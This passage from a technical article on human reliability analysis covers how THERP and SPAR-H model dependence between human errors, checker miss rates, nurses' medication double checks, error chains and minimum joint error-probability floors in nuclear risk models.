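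Whaley and Kelly have two more rules that can remove dependence altogether. They treat the second action as independent if the first error was a slip or lapse by someone who understood the situation. If it was a mistake, meaning that the person misunderstood what was happening, a second error is more likely. They also tell analysts to look for a success between the two failures, since it may show that the crew had already corrected its thinking. A cut set, the smallest combination of failures that together cause the accident, doesn't list successes, so the analyst has to trace the whole sequence of events to find one.

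Whaley and Kelly's rule about slips seems to contradict THERP, in which forgetting two paired switches, a lapse, is the standard case of complete dependence. They are consistent if the rule covers only separate human failure events, because both switches would normally belong to the same event. But tiredness could also cause slips in two separate events. Whaley and Kelly would account for this through the performance shaping factors, which SPAR-H uses to multiply each error probability. If the analyst applies the multiplier for tiredness to both actions, adding dependence for the same reason would count its effect twice.

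The mindset argument improves on looking up four factors because the analyst has to state what links the two errors, which a colleague can then dispute. But the evidence for it is indirect: it comes from general research on thinking and memory, and Whaley and Kelly offer no measurements of how often an alarm or a new shift changes a crew's mind. They acknowledge that much of their guidance is new and that nobody has evaluated it for current risk-modelling practice. The argument also requires details that analysts may have after a real event but seldom have when they build a plant's basic risk model.

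The argument also doesn't help much with the choice between low, moderate and high dependence. Once an analyst has found a compelling reason, Whaley and Kelly offer no guidance on the level beyond the existing table. They allow analysts to depart from the table if they can justify another level, and under the 2011 guidance analysts should document their assumptions.

### Levels for subtasks and for whole tasks

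This advice comes from a complaint about how SPAR-H borrowed from THERP. Whaley and Kelly say that THERP deals with dependence only among subtasks, such as pressing buttons and turning switches. At that scale dependence is normal, and an analyst has to justify assuming independence. SPAR-H applies the same levels to whole human failure events, each made up of several tasks with their own subtasks. The reasons for dependence are different at this larger scale. A person may forget two adjacent switches because he thinks of them as one item, but he wouldn't think of diagnosing a leak and starting a pump an hour later that way. Whaley and Kelly conclude that human failure events are normally independent of each other, and that the analyst should have to justify assuming dependence.

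The difference in scale explains why the SPAR-H table can give such high levels. Using two switches in the same room within a few minutes is good evidence that an operator treats them as a unit. Shared location and timing are much weaker evidence of this for two long tasks, because the control room crew does most of its work in the same room anyway.

But the description of THERP is too simple. Swain and Guttmann call dependence the rule for human events, yet they usually assume zero dependence between the steps of a written procedure, which are as close to pressing buttons as anything in the handbook. The tax return is a whole task, and some of its levels are high or complete. In both cases, the level depends on whether the cause of the first error is still there when the second action begins. This is close to Whaley and Kelly's own test.

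They also suggest that human failure events might be independent almost by definition, because the boundaries between them mark the points where dependence breaks. This is the weakest part of the case. Analysts draw those boundaries to suit the risk model, and crossing one doesn't make a confused crew less confused. The argument would hold only if analysts placed each boundary where the crew receives new information, and even then the information would break the dependence, not the boundary.

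### A worked pair of control-room actions

Whaley and Kelly illustrate their approach with a real event at a pressurised-water reactor that was shut down with its vessel head loosened for removal. Testing of the main generator's voltage regulator caused an electrical disturbance, which made a relief valve open and stay open. About 2,000 gallons of coolant drained into a tank, lowering the level in the reactor system by about 15 inches. The operators recognised the problem and stopped the loss within 17 minutes.

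The NRC then estimated how likely such an event was to end in core damage. The most important cut set contained two human failure events. In the first, the operators fail to diagnose the loss of coolant before they lose shutdown cooling. In the second, they fail to start injecting water within the 70 minutes available.

Under the THERP guidelines, most signs point to a strong link. Operators who don't believe the coolant is falling have no reason to add more. The same people perform both tasks in the same control room, and both tasks concern the amount of coolant. The time between the tasks weakens the link somewhat. An analyst could reasonably hesitate between moderate and high dependence, and the rule in such cases is to choose high.

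The SPAR-H table gives complete dependence if the analyst considers the two actions close in time, and moderate dependence otherwise. The crew and the location are the same for both actions, and there are additional cues, because the pumps begin to cavitate (they draw in vapour along with the water) and alarms sound as the water level falls.

Whaley and Kelly assign zero dependence because they judge that the alarms and failing pumps would force the operators to reassess and recognise the loss.

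Suppose, for illustration, that each action has a basic HEP of 0.01.

| Basis for the choice | Level | Second fails, given that the first failed | Joint HEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whaley and Kelly's judgement | ZD | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| SPAR-H table, not close in time | MD | 0.151 | 0.0015 |
| THERP guidelines, higher level when in doubt | HD | 0.505 | 0.0051 |
| SPAR-H table, close in time | CD | 1 | 0.01 |

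The joint HEP varies by a factor of 100, although every row describes the same crew, alarms and two tasks. Within the SPAR-H table, the judgement about time alone changes the joint HEP by a factor of 6.6.

Complete dependence is hard to defend here because it means that a crew that missed the falling level would never respond to the alarms. Zero dependence is also hard to accept because it means that a crew that has just misunderstood the situation is no more likely than any other to fail at the next task. Whaley and Kelly give an example in which the first failure might happen because the operators disbelieve their level readings, and their own list of compelling reasons for dependence includes disbelieving indications. They also warn that dependence is more of a concern during shutdown, when the crew may lack full instrumentation or adequate procedures.

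Suppose there is a 1 in 20 chance that such a crew would explain away the alarms too and fail to inject water, and that otherwise its chance of failing is the usual 0.01. The conditional HEP is then 0.0595, exactly the value THERP gives for low dependence, and the joint HEP is about six times the value for zero dependence. Low dependence seems the most reasonable level for this pair, though an analyst following the table or the THERP guidelines would not arrive at it. The event doesn't show which level is right, because the real operators noticed the loss in time and never faced the second task after failing at the first.

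### Disagreement between analysts

The four rows of the worked example come from different rules, but analysts can also disagree when they use the same rule. In a doctoral thesis on HRA methods, Ekanem (2013) notes that results vary between methods and even between analysts who apply the same method. The causes listed in the thesis include a lack of consistency, traceability and reproducibility, and the methods' inability to model dependence between human failure events explicitly. This variation is in HRA results as a whole, so it doesn't show how often two analysts would choose different dependence levels.

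Some of this disagreement comes from sharp boundaries. If one analyst draws the line for "close in time" at half an hour and another at an hour, they will put a 45-minute gap in different columns, and their levels may differ even though they agree on the facts. Researchers have tried to soften these boundaries with fuzzy logic, in which a gap can count as partly close and partly not close, so the result changes gradually as the gap grows. Experts decide in advance which rules connect the factors to a level.

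Other researchers have used evidence theory, which lets an analyst divide their confidence between levels. For example, an analyst might be 70% confident in high dependence and 30% in moderate. With a basic HEP of 0.01, the weighted conditional HEP is 0.7 × 0.505 + 0.3 × 0.151, or about 0.40. This value reflects the analyst's doubt, whereas under THERP the analyst would choose the higher level and use 0.505.

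Both approaches make the reasoning easier to trace, and analysts who apply the same rules to the same ratings will get the same answer. But they may rate the factors differently, particularly when a factor is the crew's state of mind. The rules also come from expert judgement, so analysts who agree closely could all be making the same error.

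## When one person checks another's work

When one person checks another's work, the analyst doesn't have to choose a dependence level, because Swain and Guttmann state how often the checker will miss an error. They call this arrangement human redundancy. The term also covers people who check their own work, but Swain and Guttmann give such checks little or no credit.

### THERP's figures for checkers

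The figures assume that someone actually carries out the check, and that the error is in plain view and needs no interpretation.

| Type of check | Probability that the checker misses an error |
|---|---|
| Routine check with a checklist or written procedure | 0.10 |
| Routine check without written materials | 0.20 |
| Special one-off check, such as a supervisor watching a novice | 0.05 |
| Hands-on check, such as taking a separate measurement | 0.01 |
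| Check by a teammate who reads the steps aloud while the other person does them | 0.5 |
| Second check of a routine task | 0.5 |
| Third or later check of a routine task | No credit |

Swain and Guttmann had no data on checkers in nuclear plants. They extrapolated from their experience in weapons production and from studies of factory inspectors, who found between 30% and 90% of defects. Inspectors did worst when no more than 1% of items were defective, when they watched passively, and when they had to look for several kinds of defect at once. They did best when defects were more common and they had one or a few well-defined faults to find.

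The figure of 0.10 comes from the Reactor Safety Study, and the two men found no evidence to justify changing it. They doubled it for checks without written materials. They halved it for one-off checks, because someone asked by a colleague to look at something unusual will probably pay more attention. Their range around 0.10 runs from 0.05 to 0.5, so it includes a checker who misses half of all errors.

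The central figure may be too favourable for routine work. If operators make an error 3 times in 1,000, their checkers have far fewer errors to find than at the 1% rate where factory results were poorest. Swain and Guttmann reply that checks in a plant are generally less passive than assembly-line inspection, and that checkers usually know exactly what to look for. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

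### The inspector in the Reactor Safety Study

A checker can miss an error only if someone has made one, so these figures are already conditional HEPs. This is easy to overlook. In an example from the Reactor Safety Study, an operator leaves a valve in the wrong position and an inspector fails to notice. The study put the inspector's chance of failure at 0.1, which already included his dependence on the operator.

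Suppose the operator leaves the valve in the wrong position once in 100 times. The joint HEP is then 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.001. An analyst who mistook the 0.1 for a basic HEP might judge the two men highly dependent and raise the 0.1 to 0.55. The joint HEP would then be 0.0055, more than five times too high, because the analyst had counted the same dependence twice.

An analyst can also make the opposite mistake and leave out the effect of trust. If inspectors are tested on work by people they know nothing about, the result is closer to a basic HEP, and the analyst still has to add that effect. The analyst therefore needs to know what a checker believed about the person who did the work before using any figure for that checker.

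### Why checkers miss errors

Swain and Guttmann blame missed errors mainly on expectation. A checker who believes the operator is reliable assumes the work is correct, and so tends to miss even clearly visible errors. But a checker may inspect a novice's work with extra care. The draft lets analysts use 0.05 in that case, but only if they know the checker takes this extra care.

Trust affects supervisors most. When a supervisor tells an operator to restore one particular valve, the operator fails to do so about once in 1,000 times. Because this is so rare, supervisors seldom check. If the operator does forget, Swain and Guttmann estimate a 0.9 probability that the supervisor will go on believing the valve is restored, and a 0.1 probability that a side effect in the plant will alert the supervisor. The probability that the valve stays unrestored and unnoticed is therefore 0.001 × 0.9, or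 0.0009, which they round back to 0.001, the same as the operator's error rate alone.

They use the same 0.9 for the supervisor of a maintenance worker who forgets to restore an untagged valve after a repair 5% of the time, even though this error is 50 times as common and the supervisor therefore has much more reason to check. The worker forgets because he regards his job as fixing things. Asking him doesn't always help, because he may wrongly remember restoring the valve.

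Some checks required by a written procedure are not carried out. At one assembly plant, an inspector was supposed to look up the correct torque for a bolt, watch the assembler apply it with a wrench that had a built-in meter, and say whether he agreed. Swain and Guttmann would normally have expected such a check to catch 90% of errors. But the inspector asked the assembler what the torque should be instead of looking it up, and the assembler then watched the inspector instead of the meter until the inspector told him to stop. The two were together doing one person's job, so an analyst who gave credit for the check would have underestimated the joint HEP by a factor of ten.

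Checklists can fail in a similar way. For inspection rounds, the draft gives a 0.01 probability of missing a wrong setting if the inspector ticks off each item while looking at it, and 0.1 if the inspector looks at several items and then ticks them all. Swain and Guttmann assume that half of inspectors who have to use a checklist tick in batches, which gives an average of 0.055. Some reviewers of the draft thought it too optimistic to expect even half to use the list correctly.

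### Second checkers and larger crews

A plant may add a second checker. Swain and Guttmann assume high dependence between successive checkers of a routine task, which gives the 0.5 in the table. If the operator's HEP is 0.003 and the first checker has a 0.10 chance of missing the error, the chance that it gets past both checkers is 0.003 × 0.10 × 0.5, or 15 in 100,000. If the second checker were independent of the first and also had a 0.10 chance of missing it, the result would be 3 in 100,000.

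In one experiment on repeated checks, experienced inspectors at an electronics plant found 45% of the defects on the first inspection and about another 15% on each of the next two. They found far fewer on later inspections, and essentially nothing new after the sixth.

The first inspection left 55% of the defects and the second left 40%, so the second missed 73% of the defects that remained. If every inspector working first would miss 55%, the degree of dependence, a, is roughly (0.73 − 0.55)/(1 − 0.55), or 0.4. This is between moderate and high dependence and fairly close to the level in the draft. The dependence could arise without trust, because the first inspection would have removed the easy defects and left the hard ones, on which most inspectors would do badly.

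The experiment supports the high dependence level more strongly than the figure of 0.5, which holds only for small basic HEPs. For defects that a first inspector misses 55% of the time, high dependence gives a 0.775 probability that the second inspector will also miss a defect the first has missed. An analyst who copied 0.5 from the table would underestimate that probability.

The third inspection still found more than a third of what the first two had missed, so the experiment doesn't support the rule of giving no credit beyond two checkers. Swain and Guttmann defend the rule by arguing that people at work would be less motivated. The inspectors knew they were in an experiment and treated it as a challenge, whereas a third checker in a plant expects to find nothing and may see the job as make-work.

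An abnormal event brings more people into the control room, but their job is to deal with the plant, not to check a finished task. The handbook's final edition of 1983 assigns each person a dependence level according to when they become available. One operator is alone for the first minute. A senior operator then joins, with high dependence on the first operator. The handbook counts the shift supervisor as available from five minutes, with low to moderate dependence on the other operators.

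A shift technical adviser, an engineer who advises the crew, is counted from fifteen minutes into the event. The adviser's dependence on the crew is low to moderate for diagnosing the event and high to complete for the details of operating the equipment. The difference is reasonable, since an engineer who arrives late can take a fresh look at what has gone wrong but would probably have to rely on the operators to know which switch to turn.

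### Nurses' double checks

Hospitals have required double checks of medication for decades, so researchers can observe thousands of them. At a children's hospital in Sydney in 2016, trained observers watched 298 nurses on nine wards give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. A reviewer then compared the observers' notes with the patients' records, without knowing which doses a second nurse had checked.

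Hospital policy required an independent check for 3,563 of the doses, in which neither nurse tells the other what to expect. The nurses completed a double check for 94% of these doses, but only 36 of the checks (1% of the doses) were independent. In the rest, one nurse told the other something that could influence the answer, such as the name of the drug.

Where the policy required a check, there were 72 errors per 100 doses with a completed check and 71 per 100 without one. These rates are high because the reviewer counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except timing errors. After adjustment for differences between nurses, patients and working conditions, the odds of an error with a check were 0.89 times the odds without one (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). The data are therefore consistent with a moderate benefit, no benefit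 or slight harm. Each check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average, or about 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

The result doesn't give the second nurse's conditional HEP. The observers recorded what the nurses finally gave the patient, so an error that the second nurse caught in time wouldn't appear in the count. The totals would be the same with and without a check if second nurses caught nothing, or if they caught a fair number of errors but first nurses, knowing a colleague would look, made enough extra errors to offset those caught. Because only 36 of the required checks were independent, the study also couldn't show whether independent checks work.

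### Less effort when someone else is watching

Laboratory experiments can measure the loss of care directly, by comparing people who work alone with people who believe they have a partner. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* describes one in which 46 participants did three tasks at once in a simulated chemical plant, including monitoring an automated process. One group worked alone. The researchers told a second group that a crewmate would monitor the same process in parallel. They told a third group the same thing, but added that they would track each person's performance and report it back afterwards.

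Participants who merely believed that a crewmate was working with them cross-checked the automation significantly less than the other two groups did. They were also more likely to miss unexpected failures. The promise of individual feedback reduced the effect. Psychologists call this loss of effort in shared work social loafing. In a similar experiment, two partners' combined total of cross-checks was not significantly different from one person's alone.

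*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two further experiments in which participants again cross-checked an automated system while doing other tasks. Participants who had a partner and expected only their team's performance to be evaluated found about 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone, and the two partners together did no better than one person. When participants received feedback on their own performance, teams regained their advantage.

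The experiment took place in a laboratory, where a missed failure harmed nobody, so the size of the effect may differ in a plant or a hospital. But the comparison between groups shows that people can monitor less well simply because they believe someone else is monitoring too.

### Why the five levels do not capture lost effort

Dependence concerns whether two people fail on the same occasions. Lost effort makes each of them fail more often, whether or not their failures coincide. The value of a reflects dependence, while lost effort raises p, which the analyst has usually estimated from people working alone.

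Suppose a person working alone finds 90% of failures and misses 10%. If each person finds 25% fewer when working with a partner, as in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, each finds 67.5% and misses 32.5%. The table compares the joint HEP an analyst would calculate from the solo miss rate with the one that results from the miss rate in pairs.

| Level | Joint HEP from the solo rate, p = 0.1 | Joint HEP from the rate in pairs, p = 0.325 |
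|---|---|---|
| ZD | 0.010 | 0.106 |
| LD | 0.015 | 0.117 |
| MD | 0.023 | 0.137 |
| HD | 0.055 | 0.215 |
| CD | 0.100 | 0.325 |

With zero dependence, the two partners together miss 10.6% of failures, slightly more than one person working alone. An analyst who used the solo rate would have predicted 1%. Choosing a higher dependence level doesn't solve the problem, because the THERP formula never makes the joint HEP of two equally good people higher than the HEP of one. Even complete dependence gives only 10% when p is 0.1.

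This problem is worse for people who are better at working alone. If each partner finds a quarter fewer failures than they would alone, two independent partners together miss more than one person working alone whenever the solo miss rate is below one in nine. This assumes the same 25% loss at every level of skill, which nobody has shown, but a smaller loss would also be serious for very reliable people. Someone who misses 1% of failures alone and finds 5% fewer with a partner will miss about 6%.

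Observing only pairs would not reveal the problem. If the partners' misses are unrelated, each partner misses 32.5% of failures whether or not the other has missed, so a is zero. An analyst who chose zero dependence would have the right level but still get the joint HEP wrong by a factor of ten. Measuring p among people who know they have a partner or checker would correct this.

Some of the figures in the THERP handbook may already include this loss of effort. Bell and Swain (1983), in *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, say that the handbook's estimates apply to plants with roughly average administrative control, which covers the checking a plant requires and how well people carry it out. Operators in such plants know that colleagues will check some of their work. But the estimates are largely judgements, so nobody can say how much lost effort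 they include.

Swain and Guttmann considered whether operators make more errors because they expect a check, but dismissed the idea that a plant could be safer without the checker. The operator's HEP would have to rise enough to outweigh the checker's benefit, and they knew of no such case. This argument is strong for a checker who misses 10% of errors, because the operator would have to make ten times as many errors to cancel the benefit. It is weaker for a second checker who misses half, because the benefit disappears if the operator and first checker together let through twice as many errors. For a supervisor who misses 90%, an 11% increase in the operator's errors is enough. Swain and Guttmann's own story of the assembler who stopped reading the meter shows that a check can make the person doing the work less careful.

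Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, uses economic theory to reach the more pessimistic conclusion that a system with more redundancy can be less reliable. When any one of several people can do a job, each may leave the effort to the others. Cheng shows that this can happen but doesn't estimate how often.

### Cases where a second checker helped

The Sydney observers also recorded 1,577 doses for which hospital policy made a double check optional. Nurses asked for a check on 416 of them. There were 29 errors per 100 doses with a check and 37 without. The adjusted odds of an error with a check were 0.71 times the odds without one (confidence interval 0.54 to 0.95). The potential harm from errors was also lower with a check. Most of the difference in error rates came from wrong doses (17 per 100 with a check and 29 without).

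Independence can't explain the benefit, because only seven of these checks were independent. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask for a check, which suggests they asked when they were unsure. The second nurse then had a specific question to answer, much like the one-off checker to whom Swain and Guttmann give a miss rate of 0.05. Nurses who ask for a check may also be more careful to begin with, which would lower the error rate whatever the second nurse did.

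A smaller observational study in a Finnish adult hospital, with 32 nurses and 1,058 doses, found a larger difference. The odds of an error with a double check were 0.44 times the odds without one (confidence interval 0.27 to 0.72). But the researchers didn't define what counted as a double check, so it is unclear what kind of check the result supports.

The best evidence on what a second person adds comes from a simulation, because the researchers planted the errors and assigned the nurses at random. They told 21 pairs of intensive care and emergency nurses to double-check, and 7 of those pairs found the errors. In the single-check group, 2 of 22 pairs found them. If two people each missed the errors as often as the single-check group did, and did so independently, both would miss them 83% of the time. The double-checking pairs missed them 67% of the time, which is slightly better than independence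 would predict.

With so few pairs, that could be due to chance, and four pairs in the single-check group double-checked anyway. The result at least shows no sign of the high dependence that Swain and Guttmann assume between successive checkers. But two-thirds of the double-checking pairs still failed, and some second nurses made matters worse by hurrying the first nurse or wrongly reassuring one who had raised a concern.

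## Chains of several actions and minimum joint probabilities

The calculations so far have mostly concerned two actions or two people. But some accidents in a plant's risk model happen only if operators fail three, four or five times, and managers who don't trust a single checker may add several more checkers. The analyst then has to extend a rule for pairs to a longer chain.

### How THERP handles a chain

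Swain and Guttmann treat a chain as a series of pairs. The analyst chooses a dependence level for each successive pair of actions and multiplies the resulting probabilities. In their example, three tasks have basic HEPs of 0.001, 0.003 and 0.005, with low dependence between the first two and high dependence between the last two. The second task's conditional HEP is 0.053 and the third's is 0.5025, so all three fail with probability 0.001 × 0.053 × 0.5025, or about 2.7 in 100,000. If the tasks were independent, that probability would be roughly 1,800 times lower.

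The third task's conditional HEP depends on whether the second task succeeded, but not on whether the first did. The third task fails with probability 0.5025 if the second failed and 0.0025 if the second succeeded.

Swain and Guttmann give two reasons for this. The preceding task is generally the main influence on the next one, and the basic HEPs are so uncertain that a finer model would give false precision. They admit that the assumption is "not entirely valid" and tell analysts who don't believe it holds in a particular case to estimate the conditional probabilities directly. They did so themselves for the technician who checks three setpoints.

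They also dropped the assumption for an operator who walks round the plant once a day without a checklist. They put the chance that he overlooks a particular item that is in the wrong state at 0.9 on the first day. If he keeps missing it, the chance rises to 0.95 on the second day, 0.975 on the third and soon 0.999, because each miss halves the chance that he will notice it the next day. Over 30 days, he has only a 20% chance of finding the item.

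Suppose they had instead assumed high dependence on only the previous day's round. The chance of a miss would then have stayed at 0.95 from the second day onwards, and the operator would have had an 80% chance of finding the item within the month. Both versions are guesses about how attention fades. Both give the same probabilities for the first two days, so even perfect data on two rounds couldn't show which was right.

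### Why data on pairs do not settle the result

The same problem arises when several people check one item. Suppose each has a basic HEP of 0.1 and high dependence on the person before. THERP then gives a conditional HEP of 0.55 for each person after the first, so each extra person nearly halves the probability that everyone misses the item. That probability is 0.055 for two people, 0.030 for three and 0.009 for five.

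Now suppose the misses have a shared cause. One item in 19 (a probability of 0.0526) is impossible to spot. Each person misses any other item with probability 0.05, independently of the rest. Each person still misses 10% of items overall, and any two people still both miss 5.5%. But three people all miss 5.3%, and so do five. Adding people after the second barely helps, because the impossible items get through however many people look.

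Reliability engineers use much the same idea for equipment in their beta-factor model, which assumes that a fixed share of each unit's failures affects all the units at once. Samanta and Mitra (1981), in *Modeling of Multiple Sequential Failures During Testing, Maintenance and Calibration*, argue that this model doesn't suit maintenance errors. A mechanic works through a set of valves in order, so he may restore the first correctly, forget the second and then forget the third. In a shared-cause model, a run of errors that starts partway through can only be a coincidence.

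Samanta and Mitra, who worked at Brookhaven National Laboratory, propose a model in which dependence grows with every failure. Each one closes a fixed fraction, k, of the gap between the current conditional HEP and 1. After n failures in a row, the next action fails with probability

1 − (1 − p)(1 − k)ⁿ.

With p at 0.1 and k at 0.5, the second person misses the item with probability 0.55, the same value THERP gives for high dependence. The third misses it with probability 0.775, the fourth with 0.89 and the fifth with 0.94. These probabilities follow the halving rule from the daily rounds. The table compares the models.

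| Model | Two people all fail | Three people all fail | Five people all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| THERP, high dependence | 0.055 | 0.030 | 0.009 |
| Samanta and Mitra, k = 0.5 | 0.055 | 0.043 | 0.036 |
| Shared cause | 0.055 | 0.053 | 0.053 |

The last three rows agree for two people but differ by a factor of nearly six for five. Samanta and Mitra have a good argument for growing dependence, since a person who has failed twice is more likely to have something badly wrong than a person who has failed once. But they would have preferred a separate value of k for each step, which the available data made almost impossible to estimate, so their rate of growth is also an assumption.

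Even measuring every possible pair of people, not just neighbours, would not determine the probability that everyone in a chain misses an item. Suppose two items in 11 are hard, each person independently misses a hard item with probability 0.55, and nobody misses an easy one. Each person again misses 10% of items, and any two people both miss 5.5%, as in the shared-cause example. Yet all five miss only 0.9%, the same as under THERP. The two examples differ in whether some items are impossible for everyone or merely hard for everyone, and this difference shows up only when at least three people check the same items.

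The disagreement is much larger when errors are rare. With a basic HEP of 0.01 and low dependence, THERP gives a probability of about 1.3 in 10 million that five actions all fail. A shared-cause model with the same failure probabilities for single actions and pairs gives about 5 in 10,000, roughly 4,000 times higher.

### SPAR-H's rule for third and fourth errors

The SPAR-H manual of 2005 uses a blunter method to increase dependence along a sequence. Under its rule for a "2nd, 3rd, or 4th checker", dependence is "at least moderate" if the error is the third in the sequence and "at least high" if it is the fourth. An analyst may assign a lower level for a compelling reason, but must document that reason.

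Suppose four actions each have a basic HEP of 0.01, and the analyst would otherwise choose low dependence throughout. The probability that all four fail is then 2.1 in a million. Raising the third action to moderate dependence and the fourth to high increases this to 45 in a million, about 22 times as much.

In their 2011 guidance, Whaley and colleagues report that analysts had been applying the rule where nobody intended it. They restrict it to people who check an action as part of a recovery, who stand over the operator's shoulder, and whose relationship with the operator gives a psychological reason for dependence. The rule doesn't apply merely because a human failure event is the third or fourth in a cut set. They couldn't think of any cut set in which the second event was a check on the first.

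This leaves most chains in a risk model with no minimum level. That is consistent with Whaley and Kelly's view that dependence needs a lasting mindset, but the argument for growing dependence also applies beyond checkers. An analyst has more reason to suspect a persistent misunderstanding when a crew has failed at three different tasks than when it has failed at one.

### Finding the combinations in a full risk model

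The analyst has to find the chains before assigning any levels, but the modelling software may already have discarded them. A large model produces so many cut sets that the software drops those with a frequency below a cutoff, typically 1 in a trillion (10⁻¹²) per year. This step is called truncation.

*Human Reliability Dependency Analysis and Model Integration Process* (Grobbelaar, Hirt and colleagues, 2014) gives an example with three human failure events whose basic HEPs are 0.01, 0.0001 and 0.01. If the events are independent, their joint HEP is 1 in 100 million. With dependence, the conditional HEPs are 0.01, 0.5 and 0.06, and the joint HEP is 3 in 10,000, which is 30,000 times higher.

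Suppose the accident also needs an initiating event that happens once in 100 years and a pump that fails once in 1,000 demands. If the errors are treated as independent, the cut set has a frequency of 10⁻¹³ per year, so the software drops it and the analyst never sees it. With dependence, its frequency is 3 × 10⁻⁹ per year, which is 3,000 times the cutoff.

The remedy is to make the human errors look very likely until the analyst has dealt with dependence. The procedure has six steps.

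1. The analyst sets every HEP for actions after the initiating event to 1, so that human errors can't push a cut set below the cutoff.
2. The software generates the cut sets.
3. The analyst, usually with software, picks out every combination of two or more human failure events.
4. The analyst puts the events in each combination in time order and assigns a dependence level to each event after the first.
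5. The software substitutes the resulting joint HEP wherever the combination occurs. It starts with the largest combinations, because a pair may be part of a group of four, and treating only the pair would leave the other two events uncorrected.
6. The software recalculates the plant's risk, and the analyst looks for combinations that the first pass missed.

The first step often fails in practice. Grobbelaar and colleagues report that a model with more than about 100 human failure events may be too large to solve with every HEP at 1. The analyst then has to lower the HEPs in steps of 0.1 or raise the cutoff, and either change can lose combinations. They advise against setting HEPs below 0.1. Any unanalyzed combination that appears later keeps its high HEPs and will overstate the risk until someone analyzes it.

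Even a successful run produces a lot of work. A model with 89 human failure events gave about 1.6 million cut sets and 1,292 different combinations. Another model, with 160 events, gave 24,331 combinations, even with the HEPs lowered to 0.1 and the cutoff raised tenfold. At five minutes each, the second model's combinations would take one person about 2,000 hours, or roughly a working year.

Software therefore applies general rules to all the combinations and ranks them by their possible effect on risk, so that people can study the most important ones. This is probably unavoidable, but it means nobody considers what the crew would have been thinking in most of the combinations. If the rules wrongly classify the actions in a combination as independent, that combination may rank too low in the final results for anyone to notice.

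The search usually covers only part of the possible chain. *Dependencies in HRA* (He, Andersson and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 16 nuclear plants and technical organisations. All but one modelled dependence among operator errors made after an accident had begun, but only one modelled dependence between those errors and earlier mistakes, such as a valve left shut after maintenance.

### Minimum joint HEPs

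Multiplying the human error probabilities (HEPs) of several actions can give a result too low to be credible. Many analysts therefore use a minimum joint HEP, a lower limit on the probability that all the actions fail. He and colleagues compare the limits used in several countries and methods.

| Guidance | Limit | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| NRC good practices (NUREG-1792) | 10⁻⁵ | All the human failure events in one accident sequence or cut set |
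| Swiss regulator (ENSI-A05) | 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻⁶ with support from an emergency team | Operator actions in one accident sequence |
| UK approach | 10⁻⁴ for one operator, 10⁻⁵ for a team | Human performance; analysts may justify 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁷ when there is much more time, such as over 12 hours |
| THERP | 10⁻⁵ for two related tasks by one person, 10⁻⁶ for one person checking another | A prompt to reconsider the dependence level |
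| SPAR-H | 10⁻⁵ | A single HEP, with no limit for several actions |

The NRC's good-practice guide suggests a minimum joint probability of 10⁻⁵ unless the analyst can justify something lower. The people who wrote the guide told Whaley and colleagues that they mainly wanted to make sure analysts considered dependence and hadn't meant to set a hard limit. Presley, Parry and colleagues report in *Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA* (2016) that many users treated it as one. Later guidance repeated the figure, sometimes relaxing it to 10⁻⁶.

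EPRI's 2010 guidance on minimum values, report 1021081, uses a floor for a different purpose. Presley and colleagues describe it as a screening value that an analyst can use instead of a detailed dependence analysis. Grobbelaar and colleagues similarly consider a floor necessary when there is no detailed analysis, but generally unnecessary when there is one.

### The argument for a floor

The case for a floor is that every model leaves things out. Whaley and colleagues give the example of heart attacks, which they say kill men in their forties at a rate of about 1 in a million per hour. This hardly matters if an operator's HEP is 1 in 1,000, but an HEP of 1 in a million can't be right if the operator is just as likely to die of a heart attack. Their rate comes to nearly 1% a year, which seems high, but with a lower rate the same problem would arise at a slightly smaller HEP.

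A heart attack is a better reason to set a minimum HEP for one person than for a whole crew, since the other crew members could carry on. Presley and colleagues list causes that could affect everyone, including errors in the procedures, a simulator that doesn't behave like the plant, and a poor safety culture. They cite a review of 35 events at nuclear plants, most of which involved 6 to 12 failures that had little significance individually. Standard HRA methods leave out many such failures.

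A floor on the joint HEP is in effect a crude model of shared causes. A floor of 10⁻⁵ assumes that once in 100,000 times a shared cause will make every human action in the chain fail, however many there are. Unless dependence is complete, THERP's formula has no such floor, because each additional action multiplies the joint HEP by a number below 1.

### The argument against applying it everywhere

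An analyst who applies the floor to every combination can count the same cause more than once. Presley and colleagues take two cut sets with the same initiating event. One needs human failures 1, 2 and 3, and the other needs 1, 2 and 4. With a floor of 10⁻⁵ on each, the model adds them and gives a probability of 2 in 100,000 that one or other combination occurs after the initiating event. But if the floor represents an operator's heart attack, the same heart attack would cause both combinations, so the correct total is 1 in 100,000, and a model with a hundred such cut sets would count the heart attack a hundred times.

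An analyst could avoid this by modeling the heart attack as a separate event, which the software would count only once. This doesn't work for a floor in general, because nobody has specified which causes it represents or which combinations share them.

A floor also hides differences between accidents. An accident in which the crew has two or three chances to recover may have the same joint HEP as one in which it has four or five. Plants use accident rankings based on these values to decide what operators should practise, so the distortion could misdirect training. The plant also can't tell from the floor what to fix. In some models, the floor makes the calculation much slower because many more cut sets stay above the cutoff.

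Presley and colleagues would leave the floor out of the main model and use it as a test. The analyst first calculates the risk with the best available dependence analysis, then repeats the calculation with the floor applied to every combination, including those that truncation had removed. If the plant still meets its safety criteria, the analyst records the result and stops. If it doesn't, the analyst examines the accidents responsible and works out whether anything could plausibly make all the actions in them fail.

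This seems the best use of a floor, because it shows the uncertainty without basing the outcome on an arbitrary number. But the test's usefulness depends on the value chosen. Presley and colleagues suggest 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁶ for accidents that start inside the plant, and concede that neither has any particular technical basis.

For the five actions with basic HEPs of 0.01 and low dependence, a floor of 10⁻⁵ raises THERP's joint HEP about 80-fold. The result is still only one-fiftieth of the shared-cause figure of 5 in 10,000. If a shared cause links the actions, a plant could pass the test at 10⁻⁵ and still badly underestimate its risk.

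## What the data say about the five values

Swain and Guttmann called their values interim and hoped that data would replace them. More than four decades later, analysts still use 1/20, 1/7 and 1/2. Kim, Kim and Park (2022), in *Procedure Progression Similarity, an Aspect of Dependence between Human Failure Events*, compare six HRA methods and find that they choose the level in different ways but mostly use the same formulas to turn it into a probability, so an error in the fractions would affect most of the field's calculations.

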